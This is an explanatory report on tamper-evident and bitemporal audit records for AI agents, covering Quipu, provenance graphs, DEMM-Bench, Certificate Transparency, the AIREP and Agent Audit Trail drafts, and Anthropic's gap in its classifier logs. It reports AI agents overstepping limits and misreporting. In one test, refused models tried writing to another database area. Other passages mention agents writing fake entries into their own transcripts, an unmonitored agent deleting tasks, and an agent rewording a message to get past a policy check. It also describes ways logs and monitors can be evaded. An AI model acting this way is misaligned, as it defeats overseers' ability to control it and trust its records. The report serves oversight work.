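Quipu keeps the rule itself in the database, whereas VeriWeave's audit log keeps only a hash and the policies are in a separate repository. A VeriWeave replay therefore depends on the company keeping every old set of policies. Unlike Quipu's individual signatures, VeriWeave's log protects against the removal of entries, because each entry's hash is computed partly from the previous one and removing an entry breaks the chain. According to the VeriWeave paper, someone with full control of the log could still rewrite all of it, unless the company keeps a copy of the latest hash elsewhere or authenticates it with a key the attacker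 does not have. VeriWeave also stores the date a law became known separately from the date it starts to apply.

The main test of VeriWeave used 60,000 synthetic cases, some involving policy changes. The system decided 98.9 per cent correctly. When its handling of policy versions and dates was switched off, accuracy fell to 91.6 per cent, and it wrongly allowed about 6.7 per cent of all cases, up from none. But the answer key was built on the same ideas as the software, so a high score was likely.

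A second test used 150 invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian law, which two people labelled independently. VeriWeave agreed with them on 80 per cent. In all 30 disagreements, it sent for review an action that both people would have allowed. Neither test involved a real incident.

### What the history costs

In the Census run, Quipu's median write time was 2.7 milliseconds when the write had to pass a rule, 1.3 when no rule covered it, and 0.7 with the checks switched off. All three are negligible next to a call to a language model, which commonly takes a second or more. Brown cautions that latencies from a single run are only illustrative.

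Brown measured storage from 1,000 to 20,000 episodes, the units in which writers submit material, and found that it grew steadily by about 8.3 kilobytes per episode. If the trend continued, a million episodes would take about 8.3 gigabytes, which costs little to store.

Quipu's weak point is slow queries. Search time grows with the square of the store's size, and one query that followed two links took 133 seconds. An investigator could wait that long, but on the same trend the query would take almost four hours in a store ten times larger. A prototype that holds the data in memory cut the query to 0.15 milliseconds, but it uses about 385 bytes of memory for each fact.

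This slowness seems to come more from Quipu's query software than from the dates. Datomic's documentation page *Database Filters* explains that queries about the present do not have to search past data, however much history the database holds. XTDB keeps separate indexes for current and historical data for the same reason.

### What the rules do not cover

In another test, Brown gave the recording task to four Claude models, three times each. The models saw the reasons for each refusal but not the rules, and had one chance to revise. Every model fixed all its labelling and vocabulary errors. Editing the record could not fix one refusal, because the household belonged to a district where the writer had no authority.

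In five of the twelve attempts, the model then tried to put the record in a part of the database where it did have permission to write, and Quipu rejected the record each time. In all three of its attempts, Opus 5 declined to falsify the record and wrote its objections into it instead. In one attempt, Fable 5 correctly sent the record through the people responsible for that district. Haiku 4.5 once assigned the household to the wrong district, and Quipu accepted the entry because no rule specified which district a household belonged to.

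That false record would have a signed approval, and replaying the decision would approve it again. A verdict establishes that an entry satisfied the rules, not that the entry was true. The refusals could still help. If an investigator found a refused entry for a household in one district and a later accepted entry for the same household in another, they would have good reason to look further.

Companies also enforce rules that they never enter in the database. Brown replayed five decisions by a working tool that guards edits to code, and the audit found two violations. The tool had been enforcing a limit set in its local configuration that was not among the rules stored in Quipu, so Quipu's history alone would not have shown that the limit existed.

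All of this evidence comes from one person, Brown, who built the store, wrote the benchmark and ran it, with Claude's help in programming and drafting. Brown has archived the code and results, so others can repeat the run. That could confirm the figures, but it would not show how the store handles a real company's records and amendments.

The rules in Census also suit this method unusually well, because a query can test them with a yes or no result. OpenAI's ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm can't be tested that way. Quipu could store the wording of such a rule with both dates, but a person or another model would have to judge whether each reply broke it, and a second judge might disagree.

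## PROV-AGENT and DEMM-Bench: provenance graphs and whether they hold enough

Quipu records which rule an agent's entry passed, but not the prompts, model calls and tool replies that led the agent to write it. A provenance graph records those steps, so an investigator can follow the links from a harmful action back to its source. Researchers have shown that software can build such graphs with little overhead, but they have done much less to test whether the graphs contain what an investigator needs.

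### How PROV describes the history of a result

The usual starting point is PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV has three kinds of node. An entity is a thing, usually a piece of data, such as a file or an email. An activity is a process that takes place over some time, such as a calculation. An agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility, which may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. PROV also defines the links between them:

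| Link | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Used | Activity | The entity it took as input |
| Was generated by | Entity | The activity that produced it |
| Was derived from | Entity | An earlier entity it draws on |
| Was informed by | Activity | An earlier activity whose output it relied on |
| Was associated with | Activity | The agent responsible for it |
| Was attributed to | Entity | The agent responsible for it |

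The links point from a result towards its origins, which is the direction an investigator wants to go.

PROV has no node types for language models, so *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. An AI agent is a type of PROV agent, and tool actions and model calls are types of activity. Prompts and responses are entities, and each model call also links to a record of the model's name, provider and settings, such as the temperature. Steps that involve no AI go into the same graph. Some agent software already saved prompts and responses, but separately from the rest of the work, so it was hard to trace a bad answer into the calculations that relied on it.

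To capture all this, a developer marks each tool's code with a one-line label and sends model calls through a wrapper that saves them. Flowcept, an open-source program from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, then builds the graph. If the developer forgets to mark a tool, the graph has no node for it, and an investigator may not notice the gap.

### Tracing the refused refund

The shop's refusal on 10 March, based on an outdated 30-day limit, makes a small graph.

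| Node | Kind | Link back |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal email | Entity | Generated by the sending step, attributed to the refund agent |
| Sending step | Activity (tool) | Informed by the model call |
| Model call | Activity | Used the prompt and the model |
| Prompt | Entity | Derived from the lookup's reply and the customer's order |
| Lookup's reply, "30 days" | Entity | Generated by the policy lookup |
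| Policy lookup | Activity (tool) | Used row A of the policy table |
| Row A, "30 days" | Entity | Generated by the entry of 1 January |
| Entry of 1 January | Activity | Associated with the policy team |

An investigator starts at the email and works down the table. The lookup's reply and row A both contain 30, so the wrong figure came from the shop's own records. If the reply had contained 60, the error would have come from the model call. If the prompt had not been linked to any lookup, the limit would have come from somewhere else, such as the agent's system prompt or training.

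Souza and colleagues illustrate the same kind of search with a metal 3D printer, where an AI agent chooses the settings for each layer and takes its earlier choices into account. If a choice at layer 2 looks wrong, a researcher can trace it back to its prompt and the sensor data behind it, or forward to every later layer it affected.

A flat log could hold the same events in time order, and for one customer that would probably be enough. But if the shop's agent handles hundreds of customers at once, the lookup just before a refusal may belong to another customer. Aryan and Ekaputra, in *Semantic Provenance and Policy-Aware Explanations for Agentic Coding Systems*, point out that developers usually search logs with text tools, and that a new version of a tool can break the matches between fields. Their system stores the links explicitly. It also stores the actions that a policy blocked, with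 the reason, so a developer can look up why something did not happen.

These links are weaker evidence of cause than they look. Aryan and Ekaputra's software links each action to the one immediately before it. In their sample trace, a blocked network command is therefore "informed by" a run of tests, apparently just because it came next. Even a well-chosen link from a prompt to a response shows only that the model received the prompt. In *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, Alnasir (2026) similarly points out that when a model decides what to run, a record that task B followed task A does not explain why the model chose B over C. According to the review, the record needs at least the model version, the input, the rule or threshold for the decision, and the resulting choice. Investigators still need a replay to find out whether one input changed the outcome.

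### Corrected sources

Provenance records do contain dates. A sample record in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) gives the inputs and outputs of one chemistry calculation, the machine it ran on, and its start and end times to the microsecond. The record has no field for the period during which the inputs were true.

This becomes a problem when somebody corrects a source. Suppose the graph contains only a pointer to "refund policy", and staff overwrite the policy on 12 March. The trace now ends at a 60-day limit, which the model appears to have ignored. Storing a copy of the old figure in the graph fixes this, but then the trace doesn't show that the figure was wrong. If the node refers to row A in the bitemporal table, the investigator can see that the agent read what was on file and that staff later replaced it.

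The dates are even more useful after the correction, when the shop follows the links forwards from row A to find every other customer who lost out. Without dates, this search returns every decision since 1 January that relied on the 30-day limit, most of which were correct. Valid time limits the search to decisions from 1 March, when the new window began, and recorded time ends it on 12 March, when staff entered the correction. Within those days, the shop needs to reopen only refusals for purchases between 31 and 60 days old.

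### What researchers have measured

The PROV-AGENT paper contains five example queries on a workflow that imitates the printer system, but no measurements of speed or accuracy. *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL* (Rosendo, Souza and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, has some such measurements and describes using Flowcept's agent graph during a 40-day experiment on how plants respond to nickel. Aryan and Ekaputra timed a coding agent that repaired failing tests in one small project.

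| System | Cost of recording | Time to answer a query | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROV-AGENT, imitation printer workflow | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Flowcept in the plant experiment | Under 1% of running time | 3 to 10 seconds, in plain language | Not measured |
| Aryan and Ekaputra's coding agent, 15 runs | Not measured | Median 12.7 to 30.6 milliseconds | Planned |

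The overhead of under 1 per cent is encouraging, but some requests in the plant experiment involved supercomputer jobs that took minutes or hours, so the time spent recording was bound to look small beside them. An agent that makes many quick database calls might slow down more. The coding agent's largest graph file had only 2,058 links and took up 157 kilobytes, so its fast queries are weak evidence of how quickly a company could search a year of records.

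The empty accuracy column is the more serious gap. Aryan and Ekaputra's first research question was how accurately their queries reconstruct the path of a decision. They plan to compare the answers with human-labelled traces, but so far have published only timings.

The plant experiment gives some reason to want that test. The system can produce a provenance card, a summary of one analysis that lists each step, the model's name, the location of its checkpoint, its training date and a hash. That is close to a run manifest. However, the sample card lists the same hash and code repository for both the model and a separate package that measures the plants, so the hash probably identifies a version of the code. If so, somebody could swap the checkpoint file without changing the card.

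In a sample conversation from the same paper, a biologist asks for the phenotypes (observable traits) of the best plants and gets the answer "BESC-856", which looks like the name of a plant line. The stored records may be correct even when the language model misreports them. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* describes a partial safeguard, in which the model sees a description of the available fields and writes a database query that an investigator can inspect and run again.

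### DEMM-Bench

Having a graph is different from being able to answer questions with it. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, built a test of that difference, based on a scheme called the Decision Evidence Maturity Model. The benchmark covers eight properties of a decision that an investigator may have to establish. The refund graph, with its policy node tied to the bitemporal table, would do as follows:

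| Property | What an investigator has to establish | In the refund graph |
|---|---|---|
| Actor identity | Who or what acted | The refund agent |
| Principal authority | On whose behalf, and with what approval | Missing |
| Action boundary | What the agent requested, what it could do and what it did | The refusal, but not the agent's limits |
| Policy basis | Which rule applied | Row A, with both dates |
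| Decision basis | What evidence or reasoning supported the decision | The prompt, including the figure it contained |
| Data and resources | What the agent read or changed | The policy table and the order |
| Lifecycle context | Which versions of the model, prompt and tools were in use | The model's name only |
| Verification strength | Whether anyone can check the record, for example with a signature | Missing |

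So a graph that traces the wrong figure perfectly well still leaves half of the properties partly or wholly unresolved. The model's name is an especially weak entry, as in the Raine case, which involved successive versions of GPT-4o.

Solozobov generated 64 synthetic cases by combining eight record formats with eight conditions. The formats include PROV graphs, signed delegation tokens and the logs of a firewall for tool calls. One condition leaves the record intact and the other seven damage it. Fixed rules determine which of the eight properties each record can still establish, which gives 512 reference answers. Only the eight undamaged cases count as sufficient.

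The simplest checks each look for one type of object. The trace check passes any case with a trace of the decision, the ledger check passes any case with an entry in an audit ledger or something similar, and the schema check passes any record in a valid format. The table shows how many of the eight cases each check wrongly passed.

| Condition | What the damage does | Trace check | Ledger check | Schema check |
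|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing delegation | Removes the evidence of who authorised the agent | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Missing policy | Removes the rules and policy decisions | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Missing context | Removes versions of the model, prompt and tools | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Conflicting identity | Makes the records disagree about who acted | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Partial graph | Drops links but leaves a graph that looks valid | 8 | 8 | 0 |
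| Final only | Keeps the last action and removes the steps before it | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Artifact only | Keeps documents written afterwards and removes the run's records | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **Share of all 64 cases** | | **75%** | **50%** | **75%** |

The trace check was right in only 8 of the 56 cases it classified as having sufficient evidence. The row for partial graphs matters most for systems like PROV-AGENT, because a graph can lose the link an investigator needs and still look complete.

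The percentages depend on which types of damage were chosen, so they are not estimates of how often real records fall short. Each type of damage either leaves the object a check looks for in all eight formats or removes it from all eight, so every cell is 0 or 8. The trace check's 75 per cent means that six of the eight conditions damaged the record but left a trace. Solozobov says that the cases are artificial and that the three checks are meant to be weak.

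Two stricter checks accepted all eight intact cases and wrongly passed none of the others. One requires four types of document together, and the other applies a validator made for the record's own format. Solozobov warns that a validator could approve a well-formed PROV graph with no policy in it, but that did not happen in these 64 cases. The bigger limitation is that both checks return only a yes or no, and an investigator needs to know which property is missing.

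Solozobov also tested a program that judges each property separately. It never judged insufficient evidence to be sufficient, but it classified only 288 of the 512 properties correctly (56 per cent). It did worst on the action boundary, where it got 25 per cent right. Detecting that a record is inadequate is evidently easier than identifying what is missing.

### Quipu's run on the benchmark

In *Quipu*, Brown runs the same benchmark on the store's own records. He exported the 56 decisions from the Census script, each as three records: the writer's trace, the signed verdict and the policy in force at the time. From these he made 64 cases, and a program that read their contents classified all 512 properties correctly. As in the original benchmark, only eight cases were sufficient. The perfect score therefore means that the program correctly identified what was missing from the other 56 cases,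 not that it could answer every question about them.

The three simple checks did worse on Brown's cases than on Solozobov's. Each passed every case and was wrong on 87.5 per cent. Brown deleted content from inside the records but left all three records in place, so checking that they were present could not distinguish damaged cases from intact ones. A checklist that required all three records together was wrong on 75 per cent, although Solozobov's checklist had made no mistakes.

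Brown used the benchmark's own rules to determine the correct answers, but he wrote the adapter that translates Quipu's records, the code that damages them and the program that reads them. A missing field is much easier to notice when the same person designed the format, the deletion and the reader. Brown therefore presents the result as a claim about Quipu's record format, not as a comparison with Solozobov's program.

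The published score also came after Brown added the writer's identity to the signed verdicts, which the first pass had shown was missing. That discovery may be more useful than the perfect score, because it shows a developer identifying missing evidence before an incident.

### Security findings in open-source agents

Synthetic cases cannot show how well existing agents keep records. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to assess this from public code. In April 2026 they reported 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, including the software-writing systems OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner they used rated 269 of the findings critical. About 64 per cent concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

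Nian and colleagues describe these as measurements of security, not auditability. They argue that the two go together, since a system that fails basic security checks is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence. That is plausible, but a badly secured agent could still log every command it runs, and the scan did not examine what the six projects record. The scanner placed only 134 of the 617 findings in its highest confidence tier. In *Agent Audit*, Zhang and Nian (2026) report that the scanner found 40 of 42 known weaknesses in their own set of samples, with 6 false alarms. Both also worked on *Auditable Agents*, so an independent test of the scanner would help.

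The paper's argument about missing fields is stronger than its scan. Suppose a rule requires a person's approval before an agent sends an email. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the agent followed the rule, however many events it contains. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and gets approval on the second attempt. If the log records only successful actions, this agent looks the same as one that did everything properly the first time.

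Recording more does not have to be slow. Nian and colleagues also tested Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and stores a signed record of the call, the output and the decision. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call. Its records identify the program that made the call, but not the full chain of people and agents behind it, so the benchmark's question about authority would remain partly unanswered.

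If the records are gone, investigators may still be able to recover some information from the text itself. The same paper describes a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's wording, so that someone with the key can later work out which agent wrote what. In the main tests, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens correctly. In a harder test that removed every agent identifier, this fell to between 21 and 24 per cent. The developer must set up the signal before the incident, and the method cannot show whether an agent followed a rule.

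### A trading loss that nobody could explain

*OOM-RL II* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes how missing links hindered a real investigation. Liu and Chen run a stock-trading system, and AI agents write and revise most of its code under human direction. Between March and June 2026 the account lost 14.8 per cent, while an index of large Chinese companies rose 5.7 per cent. From July to September it gained 15.2 per cent while the index fell.

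Liu and Chen could not establish the obvious explanation, that one model went through a bad market and then recovered, because the system kept changing. Their code history and notes contain seven entries between 10 March and 28 June, covering how the software loaded predictions, combined models and trained them. Each entry is dated by when someone saved the code or wrote the note, and no record shows when a change began to affect live trading. In bitemporal terms, the archive has a recorded time for each change but no valid time.

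There is also no complete set of links between the recommendations and the runs that produced them. The archive has details of 50 runs and six production cycles, but only one of the cycles is marked complete. On 30 March, for example, a change altered how the software looked up the stored models behind its predictions. An investigator looking into a bad recommendation from early April could not tell from the date of that change alone which version had produced it.

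Anyone who treated the system's output as a record of what happened would also get two other things wrong. The operator sometimes replaced recommended stocks that could not be bought when the market opened, so the account did not always hold what the system had recommended. In late June, an AI reviewer also proposed changing a date setting that had no effect in the mode then in use, and according to a note, the proposal was skipped. A graph needs separate nodes for a proposal, the decision on it and the resulting action, or it will show changes and trades that never took place.

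Liu and Chen propose a manifest for every recommendation, starting with a link to the exact run, code, settings and model files. A second link would connect each trade to the recommendation behind it, or mark the trade as manual. The record should mark any missing link, and nobody should fill the gap later with whatever "latest" then points to. They have not yet tested the scheme.

They also acknowledge that a complete manifest would have identified the version behind each recommendation but would not have explained the loss. When they controlled for three measures of trading style as well as the market, the unexplained part of the March–June result shrank from an annual rate of −58 per cent to −25 per cent and was no longer distinguishable from chance. Some of the loss may therefore have come from the type of stocks the account held rather than from a software change. Testing a particular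 change would require a replay with the old and new versions, which is possible only if the files the manifest points to still exist.

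## Certificate Transparency: detecting changed and missing log entries

A company under investigation usually holds its own transcripts, rule histories and provenance graphs, so investigators need a way to tell whether anyone has altered them since the incident. Certificate Transparency is a well-tested system for a similar problem in website security. Its public logs list the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and outsiders can check that a log's operator has not changed or removed an entry. Checking for events that nobody logged is much harder, and Anthropic had a gap of that kind for eleven months.

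### Why browsers require public logs

When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust to confirm who controls a site. Any trusted authority can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's sites that someone used to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. The security firm Fox-IT found that DigiNotar had kept most of its log files on the servers the intruder controlled, and that someone had tampered with the logs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) cites the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that a system that cannot prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably.

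Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google published the design of Certificate Transparency in 2013. The design makes a false certificate public but does not stop an authority from issuing it.

1. The authority sends a near-final copy of the certificate to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt with the time, which is a promise to add the entry within a set period, traditionally 24 hours.
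3. The authority attaches the receipts to the certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that lacks them. Chrome requires receipts from at least two log operators for certificates issued since 30 April 2018. Apple introduced a similar requirement later that year, and Firefox followed in 2025.

Google, Cloudflare and the certificate authority Let's Encrypt are among the organisations that run logs. Older logs return a signed receipt that promises to add the entry by a deadline, so anyone who holds a receipt and finds no entry after the deadline has evidence against the operator. Some newer logs add the entry before they return the receipt.

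Monitors do most of the checking. These programs copy every new log entry and can alert the owner of a site named in it. In September 2015 Google found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested, issued by an authority belonging to Symantec. Symantec's audit reported 23 improper test certificates. Google then found more after searching the public logs for a few minutes, and Symantec's next count added over 2,600. If Symantec had held the only records, outsiders would have had to accept the figure of 23.

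A public log helps expose improper certificates only if someone checks it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address operated by Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. The certificates appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when other people pointed them out. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed in much the same way, although both sides had a record of it.

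### Hash chains and Merkle trees

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain like the one in VeriWeave's audit log. Write H for the hash function, eₙ for the nth entry, hₙ for the hash stored with it and ‖ for joining two pieces of data:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ).

If someone changes the third entry, h₃ changes, and so does every hash after it. A reader who saved the latest hash can recompute the chain and find the mismatch. The same check catches a deleted or reordered entry.

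A hash chain is slow to check, though. To confirm that the first of a billion entries belongs to a chain with a known final hash, a reader has to work through all the others. Certificate Transparency uses a Merkle tree instead. The log hashes each entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash, the top hash, remains. With eight entries, the top hash is computed from one hash covering entries 1 to 4 and another covering entries 5 to 8.

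An inclusion proof is the short list of hashes that a reader needs to get from one entry to the top. For entry 5 of 8, the log supplies three:

| Step | What the reader already has | What the log supplies | What the reader computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hash of entry 5 | Hash of entry 6 | Hash for 5–6 |
| 2 | Hash for 5–6 | Hash for 7–8 | Hash for 5–8 |
| 3 | Hash for 5–8 | Hash for 1–4 | Top hash |

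If the result equals the published top hash, entry 5 is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log with 2³⁰ entries, a little over a billion, the proof contains 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. In a hash chain of that length, the proof for the first entry would need at least 32 bytes for every later entry, or about 34 gigabytes.

The proof also reveals little about other people. The shop from the refund example could show a customer that the log contains their refusal without handing over anyone else's record.

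An accidental change can permanently invalidate a log. In 2021 monitors found that a log run by DigiCert no longer matched its own signed top hash. One bit had changed, probably through a hardware fault, and DigiCert could not repair the log. Readers can prove that such a log changed, but not whether the cause was fraud or a bad memory chip. A company that adopts this kind of log for its AI systems should therefore keep a second copy on other machines.

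### How a published hash fixes the date of an entry

A log keeps growing, so its top hash keeps changing. A consistency proof shows that a newer version contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose that the shop logs its policy changes in a Merkle tree and had six entries by the evening of 11 March, when it signed and published the top hash. On 12 March staff record the late 60-day window, which adds entries 7 and 8. Write h₁₋₄ for the hash that covers entries 1 to 4, and so on. The two top hashes are

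- 11 March: H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₆)
- 12 March: H(h₁₋₄ ‖ H(h₅₋₆ ‖ h₇₋₈))

The log supplies h₁₋₄, h₅₋₆ and h₇₋₈, and the reader computes both root hashes from them. If both match the published values, the first six entries are the same in both versions. For a log of a billion entries, this proof is also only about a kilobyte.

Suppose the shop blames the firm that built its agent, claiming that the 60-day window had been on file since 1 March and that the agent ignored it. To support this claim, the shop could insert the new window among the first six entries, but that would change the top hash for 11 March. Anyone who had saved that hash, such as the firm, could expose the change. The shop could instead leave the entry in seventh place and write "recorded on 1 March" in it, but the hash from 11 March covers only six entries, so the seventh must have been added after that hash was computed.

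The recorded time of entry 7 therefore lies between the two publications. The shop could narrow this interval by publishing a hash every hour. The hashes don't restrict valid time, so the shop can still record in entry 7 that the 60-day window applied from 1 March, as an honest correction requires.

The signature alone would not be enough, because the shop holds the key and could sign a new hash today with the date 11 March. Someone outside the shop also needs to have kept the original. An outside timestamping service can provide the same protection by signing a hash together with the time it arrived.

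### Different logs for different readers

One attack would still pass all of these checks. The shop could keep two logs, showing the customer one in which the 60-day window appears on 12 March and the firm that built the agent another in which it appears on 1 March. Each log would be consistent with its own earlier versions, so neither reader would notice anything wrong until they compared top hashes. They would then have two different signed hashes for the same number of entries, which is proof of cheating.

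Independent parties called witnesses routinely compare a log's top hashes. Each witness remembers the last top hash it saw from the log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Readers then accept only a top hash that enough witnesses have signed. The work is light because a witness stores only one hash and the number of entries it covers.

The number of signatures readers should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. If f of the n witnesses are dishonest and readers require k signatures, the log cannot maintain two versions as long as 2k > n + f. With five witnesses and four required signatures, the two groups that signed the two versions must share at least three members. An honest witness never signs both, so the attack needs three dishonest witnesses. If readers required only three of the five signatures, one dishonest witness would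 be enough.

Certificate Transparency has largely managed without witnesses. Proposals for browsers to exchange top hashes did not catch on. Browsers instead rely on receipts from separate operators, so at least two operators would have to cheat to hide a certificate. This works because a few large companies watch every log closely. No such companies would watch a shop's log of its refund agent, so witnesses are more important there.

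### Two proposals for AI agents

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format for agents. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards and accepts drafts from anyone. The draft is a work in progress and expires in February 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

In Sharif's format, each record contains the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome and the hash of the previous record. The writer may also sign the record. Each session forms its own chain and should end with a closing record that gives the number of records and a hash covering all the earlier ones. A refusal must be recorded before the action would have run. In systems that the EU classes as high-risk, any action that changes something outside the agent needs one record before it and another after it, so that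 an investigator can spot an authorised action with no recorded result.

The design leaves several ways to change or delete records without detection. Signatures are optional, and the draft's example, six records of a £500 payment, has none, so anyone able to rewrite all six records could also recompute the chain. Sessions are not linked to one another and their identifiers are random, so deleting a whole session leaves no visible gap. If somebody deletes the end of a session, the remaining records look like those of a session that crashed. Sharif recommends storing each session's hash in a separate system, which helps with every session whose hash is stored.

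An operator could also remove an awkward record and cite privacy law. When operators delete a record for privacy reasons, they replace it with a marker that keeps the old hash, so later records still pass verification. Investigators can see that a record is gone, but the chain does not protect the stated reason for the deletion.

The main date in each record is the time of the event. An outside timestamp would establish recorded time, but it is optional and takes 50 to 200 milliseconds to obtain, compared with about 2 for hashing and signing. By default, an investigator gets one date and has to trust the clock of whoever wrote the record.

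*AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes a protocol that separates four things a log often merges. For the refund refusal, a decision record would show that the agent refused, a control record that it sent an instruction to the email system, an execution record that the system ran the instruction, and an effect record what somebody then observed, such as a delivered message. Evidence of one stage never counts as evidence of the next, so if an approved action has no execution record, whether it ran remains an open question.

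| | Agent Audit Trail | AIREP |
|---|---|---|
| What a signature covers | The whole record | The record's hash, which covers its content, sequence number and link to the previous record |
| Protection against rewriting the whole log | Session hashes and a second copy, ideally under someone else's control | A witness signs the latest hash, the chain's length and the time |
| Evidence of recorded time | Optional outside timestamp | The time in the witness's signature |
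| What it cannot prove | That no session is missing, or that a deletion happened for the stated reason | That a report is true, that every event has a record, or that the witness showed everyone the same chain |

Abak acknowledges that someone with a valid key can sign a false report and that a dishonest witness can sign conflicting versions of a chain. The OpenAI agents that wrote fake entries into their own transcripts could have signed those entries if their logs had been signed. Detecting conflicting versions requires comparing several witnesses or using a public log, and AIREP includes neither.

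AIREP's handling of old keys could also hurt an investigation. If a company has revoked a signing key by the time someone checks a record, the record loses its authenticated status, even if the key was valid on the day of signing. The investigator needs to know the key's status on that day, but the protocol checks only its current status because it has no independently proven date to rely on. A witness's signature might supply one, but the current rules do not use it for this purpose.

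Evidence that AIREP works is still limited. Abak mapped eleven invented scenarios onto the approval process of Hermes, an open-source agent. One outside developer's checking program agreed with the expected results in 17 of 18 cases. No two outsiders have yet produced and checked records under the same version. Abak has not measured speed or storage.

Both proposals use hash chains, so neither offers the 960-byte proof. That hardly matters for a six-record session, but an investigator checking one refusal in a long AIREP chain also needs every later link. Abak points out that short or predictable content can be guessed from its hash by trying the likely possibilities. A company could reduce that risk by adding a random number to each record before hashing it.

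### The switched-off classifier logs at Anthropic

Hashes, signatures and witnesses protect a log's integrity (its entries have not changed since they were written) but do not establish its completeness (every event that should have an entry has one). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed a large failure of completeness.

Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller programs that check conversations, to block help with biological weapons. It first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that until April 2026, the classifiers did not cover the platforms where contractors talk to the models and give feedback. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many of them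 inadequately, and the vast majority could hold open-ended conversations.

The cause was a flag intended for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". If Anthropic had kept its classifier results in a Merkle tree with published hashes and five witnesses, every proof would still have passed throughout the eleven months, because the missing results would never have entered the tree.

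Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept the conversations themselves. It used Claude Sonnet 5, a later model, to check every message people had sent in the affected period for harmful biological content.

| Transcripts flagged as high risk | Number | What staff read |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure | 757 | – |
| From exercises in which people deliberately tested the models | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
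| All others | 62 | All 62 |
| **Total** | **1,197** | **92** |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. That seems reasonable, but it rests on a new judgement by a different model. As with the moderation scores in the Raine case, a result computed afterwards cannot show what the original classifier would have done, or what people would have tried next if it had blocked them. If Sonnet 5 saw only the human side of the conversations, it could also have missed a dangerous answer to an ordinary-looking question.

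The gap also led Anthropic to revise an earlier safety assessment. In February 2026 it rated the risk from its models as very low, in a report that did not cover the feedback platforms. It now rates the risk in February as low. A bitemporal record would give both ratings a valid time of February, with recorded dates six months apart.

The company acknowledged that the discovery makes other unknown gaps more likely. According to the blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), the same report also describes an agent outside the company's monitoring that deleted a large number of tasks. Staff could not determine its intent because there were no execution logs. This case was worse for investigators because they had no second record to scan.

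### Finding entries that were never written

Sequence numbers are the usual way to detect missing entries. But if the classifier's log numbers its own entries, an exchange that skips the classifier gets no number, and the sequence has no gap. The component that receives each exchange has to assign the number before any setting can divert the exchange. Then, if exchange 4,812 skips the classifier, its number is missing from the classifier's log.

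| Check | Would it have exposed Anthropic's gap? |
|---|---|
| Sequence numbers from the classifier's own log | No, since skipped exchanges would have had no number |
| Numbers assigned on arrival, matched with classifier results | Yes, on the first day |
| Comparison with the platform's past volume of classifier entries | Probably not, because the volume had been zero from the start |
| Comparison with a separate count of exchanges | Yes, at about 400,000 exchanges a day against no classifier entries |
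| Harmful test messages sent through every route | Yes, at the first test on the feedback platforms |

Simple volume alarms would miss the case in the third row because they detect sudden drops, and this log had been empty since the safeguards were introduced. Catching it requires an expected volume from another source, such as the platform's usage figures or the contractors' pay records.

The log should also record every check, including those that found nothing. If a classifier logs only what it flags, an empty log may mean that nothing harmful happened or that the classifier was off. Nobody seems to have asked why the classifier flagged nothing, even though people were deliberately testing the models on these platforms and their harmful requests would presumably have set off a working classifier.

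The same blog post recommends keeping logging active whether or not blocking is switched on. It also suggests that an independent service write a receipt, with the task's identifier and the version of the settings, before it lets a request through. Software could then compare the receipts with the results. These measures are sensible, but each requires someone to have listed the routes by which people reach the model. Anthropic had left the feedback platforms out of its February assessment, so it might have left them out of its tests too. Unless someone supplies a list of the intended targets, AIREP's checking software reports that total coverage has not been evaluated.

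Logging from outside the monitored system helps with both deliberate and accidental gaps. For agents with higher levels of trust, Sharif recommends that a gateway or other separate component write the records. One party would run the searchable database and another would run a copy that nobody can edit, with software comparing the two every hour or day. Hugging Face's logs of the July attack were independent of OpenAI's agents in this way. A separate recorder can still have an exemption of its own, and comparing the copies won't reveal an event that reached neither.

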